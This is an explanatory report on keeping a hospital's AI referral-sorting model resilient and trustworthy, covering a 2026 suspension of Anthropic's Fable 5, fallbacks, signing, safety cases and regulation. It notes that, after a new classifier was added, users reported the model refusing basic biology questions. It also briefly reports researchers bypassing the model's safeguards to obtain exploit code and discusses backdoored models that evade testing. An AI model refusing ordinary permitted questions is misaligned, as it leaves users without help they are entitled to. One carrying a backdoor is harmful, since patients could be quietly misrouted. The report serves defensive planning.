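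Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who bypassed the model's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic argued that this didn't justify a recall, because less capable models could do the same. The government gave a less complete public explanation. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that officials feared hostile users would bypass the safeguards, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed on X that the order had been relaxed.

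On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July, about 19 days after it became unavailable. Customers who used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited a little longer, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. In a letter described in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

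### How customers fared

In *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, the website-software company Cosmic says it automatically moved every customer's AI agents from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, with no downtime (Spiro, 2026). GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot but kept other Claude models available, so programmers could pick one of those.

Other services left more of the work to their users. LLM Gateway paused the model and told customers to change their settings by hand. At Netlify, a website host, requests to Fable 5 failed, according to the copy of its status notice in Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). An application that called the model through Netlify and had no fallback would have stopped working.

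Some health services may have been affected. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. The article names no hospital and describes no harm to patients.

These outcomes probably make switching look easier than it usually is. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026) points out that the model had been live for only three days, so few organisations can have depended on it. Opus 4.8 was also still running, and many customers already had access to it. If the order had covered all of Anthropic's models, Cosmic's automatic switch to another Claude model would have failed.

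Terms.Law, a legal commentary service, observes that businesses kept operating if their contracts let them change models without renegotiating. It advises customers to define the service by its function, such as sorting referrals, because a supplier that promised only a named model may owe nothing when the law forbids that model. It also recommends setting a minimum quality for any substitute and a right to end the contract after a set number of days without service, whatever the cause. A supplier may otherwise argue that a legally required suspension doesn't count as an outage.

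Few businesses had planned for a US cut-off. In Birchall's *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (2026), Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, says almost nobody had taken the possibility seriously. Interest in self-run models then jumped. But by August, customers were again giving more weight to price and performance than to political risk, according to analysts and investors cited in 赵's *AI商业模式遭冲击*.

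### Why two suppliers can fail together

Suppose the hospital has two hosted suppliers, and each is unavailable 1% of the time, or 87.6 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down together for

0.01 × 0.01 × 8,760 hours ≈ 0.88 hours

or about 53 minutes a year. Now suppose that a tenth of each supplier's downtime has a shared cause that stops both at once. That part is 0.1% of the year, and each supplier is separately down for another 0.9%. The joint downtime becomes

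(0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009) × 8,760 hours ≈ 9.5 hours

which is about eleven times as long. Nearly all of it comes from the shared cause, so a third supplier with the same weakness would reduce it only to about 8.8 hours. Halving the shared downtime would save more than four hours.

Both calculations assume that switching takes no time. If the main supplier fails 20 times a year and staff need half an hour to switch each time, the hospital loses another 10 hours. The 1% figure can also be badly wrong in a particular year. A supplier that offered only Fable 5 would have been unavailable for about 5% of 2026 because of that model's withdrawal alone.

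Suppliers that look separate often depend on the same things:

| Shared dependency | How it could stop both | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Both suppliers rent servers from one cloud company, whose data centre fails | Ask where each supplier runs its service |
| Chips | A flaw in one maker's graphics processors or drivers forces both to shut down | Keep a fallback that can run on another kind of processor |
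| Libraries | A malicious release infects the software that calls both suppliers | Keep a separate, simpler program for reaching the fallback |
| Model hub | Hugging Face is down just when the hospital needs to download a replacement | Store verified copies locally |
| Jurisdiction | One government restricts both suppliers | Use a supplier in another country, or a local model |
| Training data | Both models learned from the same public text and share a blind spot or a backdoor | Send doubtful cases to people |

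The library that switches between a main supplier and its fallback is a shared dependency that is easy to overlook. LiteLLM is one such library, so a hospital that installed its malicious March release could have exposed the access keys for both suppliers.

Events in June 2026 also showed that competing suppliers in the same jurisdiction can be restricted at the same time. While Fable 5 was unavailable, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the US government's request, Sobhan reports. OpenAI's older models remained available as fallbacks. Choosing a supplier outside the United States may mean accepting a weaker model, and it doesn't remove every shared dependency. Nolan cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the United States and China together control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure.

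A local open-weight model avoids much of this risk. 李 (2026), in *Anthropic Fable 5 的72小时后禁封，彻底引爆了开源AI？*, goes further, arguing that no political dispute can shut down a model on a company's own servers. Nobody can remotely delete a file from a disconnected server, but a government could still outlaw using the model or supplying updates. Many of the most popular open-weight models are Chinese, and Cooley advises customers to check for trade restrictions before deploying any model.

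### Checking a fallback like any other model

A fallback has its own producer, distributor and files, so the hospital has to repeat the checks it did for the main model. An engineer verifies the fallback's signature and stores its hash, and an assessor tests it on the hospital's referrals. If the hospital skips these steps to save money, an attacker could tamper with the less protected fallback and then crash the main server so that the hospital switches to the fallback.

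Two models with the same score can make different mistakes. If each puts 94% of referrals in the right category and they never fail on the same referral, they disagree on 12%, or about 24 a day. After a switch, overall accuracy would stay the same, but patients with certain conditions might suddenly do worse. Comparing the two models on the same labelled referrals before the switch would show which patients those are.

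The fallback may also format its answers differently. The main model might answer "urgent", while another model given the same prompt writes "This looks urgent because of the weak arm." If the wrapper accepts only one-word answers and treats everything else as routine, the switch could delay scans for the patients who need them most. When the wrapper can't interpret an answer, it should send it to a person. The hospital also needs a tested prompt and template for each model.

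Gartner similarly advises organisations to choose a fallback according to the risk of each task instead of accepting the supplier's default. It recommends pausing tasks that can't tolerate lower quality or different safety behaviour. A default may not closely match the model it replaces. In June, for example, LLM Gateway listed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, as a good drop-in replacement for Fable 5. The older model might be adequate for drafting emails, but a hospital couldn't assume that it would sort referrals as well as Fable 5.

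If the hospital falls back on an earlier version of its own model, staff will already know its faults. If version 1 handled children's referrals badly, the hospital could use it for adults and send the children's referrals to a radiologist. An engineer would have to approve the old version explicitly, because software that guards against rollback attacks should otherwise refuse it.

### When to switch, and when to switch back

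The hospital needs to decide in advance what will trigger a switch, or staff may spend the first hour of an outage debating whether it is serious. It should stop the model immediately if the hash doesn't match or if a report that the model or its software is malicious is confirmed. To detect a decline in quality, the server could sort a few dozen referrals with known answers every morning and alert someone if it gets wrong an urgent one that it used to get right.

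Partial failures are harder to recognise than complete outages. On 16 July 2026, a fault at GitHub's supplier caused problems for Copilot users of Fable 5 for about four and a half hours. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) reports an average error rate of 1.4% and a peak of 30.85%. If a rule for switching to a fallback model had used the average over several hours, the problem would barely have shown up.

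A better rule is to switch based on recent requests, for example when at least 4 of the last 20 fail. If failures are independent, a batch of 20 at the peak failure rate would trigger the switch about 91% of the time. At the average rate, this would happen about once in 6,400 batches. The hospital also needs to set a minimum time on the fallback so that the system doesn't switch between two models every few minutes.

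Someone on duty must have the authority to switch to the fallback model without calling a meeting, and radiology staff need to know which model is in use. Once the main model is back, it can re-sort the referrals that the fallback sorted, and a person can review any that the fallback marked routine but the main model marks urgent.

Switching back also needs care. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reported that Fable 5 had returned around 18 or 19 June, but Anthropic's status page still listed the model as suspended on 22 June, and the report had to be corrected. Netlify marked its incident as resolved on 15 June, more than two weeks before the model returned. The hospital should therefore wait for the supplier's announcement and then send a few test requests before switching back. Systems that switch to a fallback automatically may also stay on it indefinitely. Cosmic's customers, for example, remained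 on Opus 4.8 after 1 July unless they changed the setting themselves.

Anthropic restored the service with a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks risky requests. The service now notified users when a request was blocked, then sent the request to Opus 4.8. The company acknowledged that the classifier would block more harmless programming requests than before. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users also reported that the model refused basic biology questions. A hospital that had used Fable 5 before the suspension would have needed to test it again, along with Opus 4.8, since either might now answer a referral.

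### Rehearsal

A fallback that nobody uses can break without anyone noticing. An access key may expire, a new graphics driver may stop the old model from loading, or the one engineer who knew the procedure may leave. Suppose such a failure happens at random once every two years on average. If the hospital tests the fallback once a year and repairs whatever it finds, the fallback will be broken about a fifth of the time. With monthly tests, that falls to about 2%.

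The most convincing test is to use the fallback for real work. For one quiet morning each month, the hospital could send all referrals to the fallback while the main model sorts the same ones in the background, and a radiologist could review the differences. Staff would record how long the switch took, how many referrals waited and whether any urgent ones were put in the wrong category. Running the fallback in the background would be less disruptive, but it wouldn't show whether staff know how to switch.

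Staff also need practice sorting referrals by hand. After two years of relying on the model, the department may have nobody who does this regularly, and new staff may never have done it. An occasional morning of manual sorting maintains this skill and produces fresh labelled referrals for testing the models.

Some rehearsals should disable both the main model and a dependency it shares with the fallback. For instance, disconnecting the hospital from the internet could reveal that the "local" fallback downloads its tokenizer from Hugging Face each time it starts.

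### Exit plans in financial firms

Financial regulators have made much of this a legal duty. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since 17 January 2025. It requires them to have an exit strategy for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. Such services could include a hosted AI model that screens payments for fraud.

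The strategy must cover the supplier's failure, a decline in its service and the end of the contract. The firm must identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or bring them in-house. It must document the plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. Before signing a contract, the firm must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether it already relies on the same supplier or a closely connected one.

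DORA also requires contracts for these services to include a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing them. Such a clause wouldn't have kept Fable 5 running in June, because Anthropic couldn't lawfully continue the service, so a firm can't rely on the transition period alone.

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, expects firms to plan separately for an orderly exit and a "stressed exit", such as one forced by a supplier's insolvency. Its guidance allows temporary measures, including escrow, that would be unsuitable in the long run. UK rules also require larger financial firms to set an impact tolerance, the longest disruption they can accept, for each important service and to stay within it in severe but plausible circumstances.

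None of these rules apply to the hospital, but an impact tolerance would help it choose between fallbacks. If the hospital decides that no new referral may wait more than an hour for sorting, a stored model that takes half a day to start isn't enough by itself. Staff would have to sort referrals by hand until that model was ready.

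## Using the safeguards together in a safety-relevant deployment

Once patients depend on the referral sorter, the safeguards can interfere with each other. A strict signature check can shut the sorter down at night, and an urgent repair can make last month's test results out of date. The hospital needs to settle such conflicts in advance, and how it first sets up the system matters a great deal.

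### The hospital's model from first choice to last use

Suppose the hospital starts in January 2027. An engineer and a radiologist write down what the model is for and what it must never do, such as reject a referral. Before they look at any files, they also list the signers they will accept. They choose a developer that signs its open-weight models, and hire a software company to write the wrapper code and fix faults, under a contract that includes escrow. NCSC NZ also suggests asking suppliers for audit rights and continuity requirements, which are much easier to get before the hospital signs the contract.

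The engineer skips the volunteers' compressed copies, verifies the developer's 16-bit release and compresses it in-house. The hospital then signs a manifest of everything the server will load. Some libraries on that list have no signature from their makers. OpenSSF's *From Sigstore to CRA Readiness* (2026) describes how Sylva, an open-source project that makes cloud software for telecom operators, handles unsigned components. Sylva scans them, lists their contents, patches them where needed and signs a record of its checks. If the hospital does this too, its signature will show exactly which copy of a library the engineer examined, though not who made it.

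In February, an assessor tests the exact 4-bit file with the hospital's own template, wrapper and build of llama.cpp. Small groups of patients need special attention. If the test's 300 urgent referrals include only 15 for children, a perfect score on those 15 can't rule out, at 95% confidence, a miss rate of

1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18

or nearly one urgent child in five. The hospital can collect more children's referrals for the test or have a doctor read every child's referral. After the test, the model runs silently for four weeks while staff keep sorting by hand, which gives about 4,000 new comparisons.

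NCSC NZ recommends a model registry, a list of the versions that staff have verified, tested and approved. From April, the server compares its files with that registry whenever it starts. In *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that device manufacturers assume an attacker controls the hospital's network and can alter, drop or replay messages. The server should therefore confirm that each referral came from the hospital's records system. The labelled referrals used for routine testing also need protection, because an attacker who can edit the labels can hide a decline in accuracy.

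In September, the developer releases version 2, which handles children's referrals better. The engineer treats it as a new model and repeats every step, then runs it beside version 1 for two weeks before switching. Version 1 stays on a spare server as a fallback for adults' referrals.

The software company closes in 2029. The server keeps sorting while the hospital requests the escrow deposit, compares it with the hash it recorded when the company was financially sound, and hires a contractor to rebuild the wrapper. The hospital signs the rebuilt system itself. The FDA similarly suggests that device manufacturers keep control of source code through escrow or backups, preserve the complete build environment and test suites, and plan for a supplier going out of business. When the hospital retires the model, it removes the files from the registry so no server will load them, but keeps copies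 and test results in case anyone later investigates a patient's care.

### Five failures and six safeguards

In the table below, "prevents" means that a safeguard, if staff use it properly, keeps the failure from reaching patients. "Detects" means it can reveal the failure but may miss it, and "limits" means it reduces the harm.

| Failure | Signing | Provenance | Load-time checks | Independent assurance | Escrow | Fallback |
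|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters a genuine release | Prevents | Detects | Prevents, for changes to the hospital's copy | Detects, if the assessor compares hashes | Limits, if the deposit has a clean copy | Limits |
| An impostor publishes a fake | Prevents, if the hospital accepts only chosen signers | Detects | Leaves untouched, if staff approved the fake | Detects some fakes | Leaves untouched | Limits |
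| An attacker hijacks the producer's build | Leaves untouched | Detects, if the build platform is well isolated or someone repeats the build | Leaves untouched | Detects some weaknesses beforehand | Limits, if the agent kept older deposits | Limits |
| The release is harmful from the start | Leaves untouched | Leaves untouched | Leaves untouched | Detects many faults, but backdoors less reliably | Leaves untouched | Limits, unless it shares the flaw |
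| The supplier disappears | Limits, because stored copies remain verifiable | Limits, because the records help others rebuild | Leaves untouched | Leaves untouched, unless an audit covers finances | Limits | Limits |

A fallback helps with all five failures, but for the first four, someone has to notice the problem before switching to it. Protection is weakest in the fourth row, where only independent assurance might detect the failure.

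The hospital can also have a radiologist reread a random sample of the referrals that the model marks as routine. If there are 150 of these a day, rereading 20 takes about 40 minutes. If a faulty model puts two urgent referrals in the routine pile each day, the radiologist would have a 25% chance of catching the fault on the first day and a 76% chance within a working week. Rereading is much weaker against a backdoor that affects a single patient, because the chance of picking that referral is only about 13%.

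### A failed check in the middle of the night

At 2 a.m., a power cut restarts the server and the check fails. The right response depends on which part of the check failed. If the file's hash still matches the registry, the server has the same file that the assessor tested. The signature check may have failed only because the server's clock reset and made the certificate look out of date. The model can then keep running until an engineer arrives in the morning. The exception is a revoked key, which may mean the producer discovered that a thief signed the file. If the hash doesn't match, the cause could be a failing disk or an intruder, and the doctor on call can't tell which.

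A new update that fails its check is easier to handle. The FDA recommends refusing to install any update whose cryptographic authentication is missing or fails. The current version keeps working, so the hospital only has to wait for the repair.

For a model that was already in use, the hospital has to compare the harm from stopping with the harm from continuing. Suppose three urgent referrals arrive overnight. A genuine model misses 1% of urgent referrals, or 0.03 patients per night on average, while a tampered one hides all three. If a doctor takes over the sorting, an urgent patient waits too long on one night in twenty because the doctor is busy. If nobody is free until morning, two of the three wait too long. With a 10% chance that the mismatch is due to tampering, the average number of urgent patients who wait too long is:

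| Response | Doctor free to sort | Nobody free until morning |
|---|---|---|
| Keep running the suspect file | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Stop and hand over to staff | 0.05 | 2 |
| Run a verified copy on a clean server | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Without a verified copy, stopping is better if the chance of tampering is above

(harm from an outage − harm with a genuine model) ÷ (harm with a tampered model − harm with a genuine model)

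If a doctor is free, the threshold is (0.05 − 0.03) ÷ (3 − 0.03), or about 0.7%. After an unexplained hash mismatch, nobody could be confident that the risk was that low, so the hospital should stop the model. If no doctor is free, the threshold rises to about 66%, and running a suspect file could be the less harmful choice. But this comparison counts only delayed scans. A suspect file might also contain malware that spreads to other hospital systems, which is a further reason to stop.

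The hospital can avoid most of this dilemma by keeping a verified copy ready to run. The copy should be on a separate server, because an intruder who replaced the file may still control the original server. If the only verified copy is an older version, running it would be a rollback. The FDA recommends blocking rollbacks unless they are absolutely necessary for safety, and logging any that happen. One approach it suggests is to sign new metadata that authorises the downgrade, and an engineer could prepare this metadata in advance.

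The 10% in this example is invented, and a real hospital would struggle to replace it with a measured figure. The FDA says that historical data and modelling can't establish how likely a cyber incident is. Its 2016 guidance on devices already in use accepts a reasonable worst-case estimate or a probability of one, although the FDA prefers scoring systems that rate how easily someone could exploit a flaw. Assuming the worst is sensible for a hospital with a doctor on call, but a service with no alternative would sometimes cause more harm by shutting down over a damaged disk.

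Outages can be dangerous too. The FDA cites a 2020 ransomware attack that forced a German hospital to divert patients. One diverted patient died, although prosecutors could not show that the delay had caused the death. The deploying hospital can use its fallback rehearsals to estimate how much harm an outage of its own would cause.

The FDA also recommends weighing benefit and risk before changing how a device works during a security event. The doctor on call can't do that analysis at 2 a.m., so the hospital should do it beforehand and turn the result into a short instruction. The instruction might be to switch to the spare server after any hash mismatch, sort by hand if the spare also fails its check, and call the engineer in either case.

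### When a security fix changes the model

A fix that changes any file the assessor tested makes the assessment at least partly out of date, but how much to retest should depend on the change. If the fix affects only how llama.cpp reads files, the engineer can run the old and new versions on the same 1,000 referrals, with random word choice turned off. If all the answers match, the two versions probably differ on fewer than 0.3% of similar referrals, and most of the earlier evidence still applies. A change to the weights or the chat template can affect any answer, so the assessor should repeat the full test.

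US rules make a similar distinction for devices that reached the market through a 510(k), a submission showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. In its guidance on software changes, the FDA says that a manufacturer usually doesn't need a new 510(k) for a change that only strengthens security and has no other effect on the device, or for one that restores the device to its cleared specification. A new 510(k) is likely to be necessary if the change creates or alters a risk of serious harm that the cleared device doesn't already control. Even if the changed device passes its tests, the manufacturer must still submit a new 510(k) if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

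The manufacturer has to compare each new version with the device the FDA originally cleared, not just with the previous version. The hospital should make a similar comparison, because small declines add up. If it allowed each update to miss up to half a percentage point more urgent referrals than the previous version, six updates could raise the share missed from 1% to 4%.

Manufacturers can also get approval for some changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers plans for AI-enabled devices. A plan describes the intended changes, their benefits and risks, and how the manufacturer will develop and test them. For example, the maker of a referral sorter might plan to retrain it for new referral forms and release the retrained version only if it catches at least 99% of urgent cases in a test set from several hospitals.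 The FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission for each one.

Such a plan probably won't cover an unforeseen emergency repair to the weights. According to the December 2024 text, a significant change outside the plan likely needs a new submission. The FDA also warns that deviating from the plan, for instance by failing to meet its performance criteria, would generally put the device in violation of US law.

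While the hospital tests a fix, it has to decide how long the unfixed version may run. The FDA's 2016 guidance asks manufacturers to consider how easily someone could exploit a flaw and how badly it could hurt a patient. If the remaining risk is acceptable, the FDA calls it controlled, and the manufacturer can repair the flaw in a routine update. If the risk is uncontrolled, the manufacturer needs to remedy it as quickly as possible. Malware on a blood-gas analyser, for example, might pose a controlled risk if an investigation showed that it couldn't alter results or affect essential functions.

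*FDA Issues Final Guidance on Postmarket Cybersecurity*, by Buenafe and Bierman, discusses two deadlines in the same guidance. If a manufacturer informs customers within 30 days of learning about an uncontrolled risk, fixes it within 60 days and meets certain other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce a separate duty to report the correction. This gives manufacturers an incentive to act quickly, but it doesn't mean a dangerous flaw can safely remain for 60 days.

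The hospital can reduce the risk in the meantime with what the FDA calls compensating controls. If outsiders could reach the flaw over the network, the engineer could block every connection except the one to the records system. If the flaw might change the model's answers, a doctor could read every referral marked routine. The hospital should also set a deadline, perhaps a week, based on how long testing takes. If the fix isn't ready by then, staff should sort referrals by hand until it is. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw and these controls don't stop them, the hospital should switch to its fallback immediately.

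### Signatures and audit reports in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long written them. The hospital's might begin with the claim that the model is safe enough to sort outpatient referrals, provided that staff reread a daily sample and can take over within an hour. The rest of the argument divides that claim into smaller ones:

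| Claim | Evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The server loads only approved files | Signatures, the registry and logs of load-time checks | Whether someone stole a key or tampered with the checking software |
| The assessor tested those same files | A signed test summary with a matching hash | Whether the test was any good |
| Nobody tampered with the build | Provenance records and an independent rebuild | What happened during the original training |
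| The model is accurate enough | Test results and the four-week silent trial | Rare conditions and new kinds of referral |
| The model has no dangerous hidden behaviour | Backdoor scans and comparison with the 16-bit original | A trigger that nobody tried |
| Staff catch errors and can take over | Rehearsal records and results of the daily rereading | Performance on an unusually busy day |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | All of the above | A judgement that the hospital's doctors and managers have to make |

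Signatures provide strong evidence for the first two claims and almost none for the rest. A validly signed model can still be wrong about strokes because, as the FDA says, cryptographic authentication schemes "verify data integrity, but do not verify data validity".

A supplier's security audit is evidence only that the supplier had suitable procedures during the audit period, so the hospital should cite the audit's scope and dates as well as its conclusion.

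The claim about hidden behaviour will remain weak whatever tests the hospital buys, so the safety case should rest partly on limiting the damage. For example, the hospital could argue that even a model with a backdoor can only change the order of scans, because it can't cancel a referral, and that a doctor reviews any referral that has waited longer than two days. The safety case should also state that a backdoor could still cause harm under these limits, since a stroke patient could suffer badly within two days.

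The FDA asks manufacturers for several of the same elements. It recommends that they assess safety and security risks separately, document which controls and tests address each threat, explain or link to the evidence behind their security claims, and state their assumptions. The hospital can use its own assumptions to decide when to review the safety case. If the safety case assumes that the signing key is secure and doctors use the current referral form, the hospital should review it when the key is revoked or the form changes.

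### What current rules require

None of the rules and guidance below makes signing a legal requirement by name. Some make it hard to comply without signing or something equivalent:

| Rule or guidance | Status and date | Position on signing |
|---|---|---|
| Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Binding since 29 March 2023 | Requires cybersecurity but doesn't name signing |
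| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Current version issued on 3 February 2026; not binding | Recommends authenticating software before installing and running it |
| Article 15 of the EU AI Act | Binding from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | Requires cybersecurity but doesn't name signing |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Requires protection against unauthorised changes and secure updates but doesn't name signing |
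| Eight-country guidance on AI supply chains | First published on 16 October 2025; not binding | Recommends hashes and signatures |

Section 524B took effect 90 days after its enactment, according to the FDA's *Cybersecurity* page. It applies to manufacturers seeking permission to market a "cyber device", meaning one that has software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA interprets this broadly enough to include a device with a USB port. The manufacturer must submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities and a list of the software components. It must also provide regular updates for known unacceptable vulnerabilities and, as soon as possible, fix critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks.

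The FDA only recommends signing, but manufacturers can't safely ignore the advice because the agency can treat weak cybersecurity as a reason to refuse a device. In one of its examples, alarm software for a nursing station lacks the encryption it needs against a newly identified threat. The FDA would probably reject the submission if the manufacturer couldn't provide adequate data. A manufacturer that didn't sign its updates would likewise need to show that another method protected them.

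Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Robustness measures can include backup or fail-safe plans. Where appropriate, a system must also have measures against poisoned training data and tampered pre-trained components. A provider could use signatures to detect tampering with those components.

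According to Cooley, the amendments that postponed these duties became law on 27 July 2026. Cooley also lists a date that is not in the table, 2 August 2030, for systems intended for public authorities, so a public hospital would need legal advice on which date applies.

Systems on the market before the relevant date can generally continue without meeting the new requirements unless their design changes significantly. This gives suppliers a reason to postpone improvements. A small security patch probably wouldn't count as a significant change, but replacing the model might, and the supplier would then have to meet the full requirements. The hospital should ask its supplier how it will handle a model replacement, so that an old model doesn't stay in use just to avoid those requirements.

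The Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected hardware sold in the EU. It excludes products that fall under EU medical-device law, so it may apply to the hospital's general software but not to a referral sorter sold as a medical device. Reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, and a full notification within 72 hours (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026). A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. A manufacturer can meet these reporting deadlines without giving the hospital a fix within three days.

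The eight-country guidance, which the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) published first, is the most specific about AI models but has no legal force. Each organisation decides which measures to prioritise based on its own risks. A hospital that skipped signature checks could say that it had considered the guidance, but it would struggle to defend that choice for a model used to decide which patients wait.
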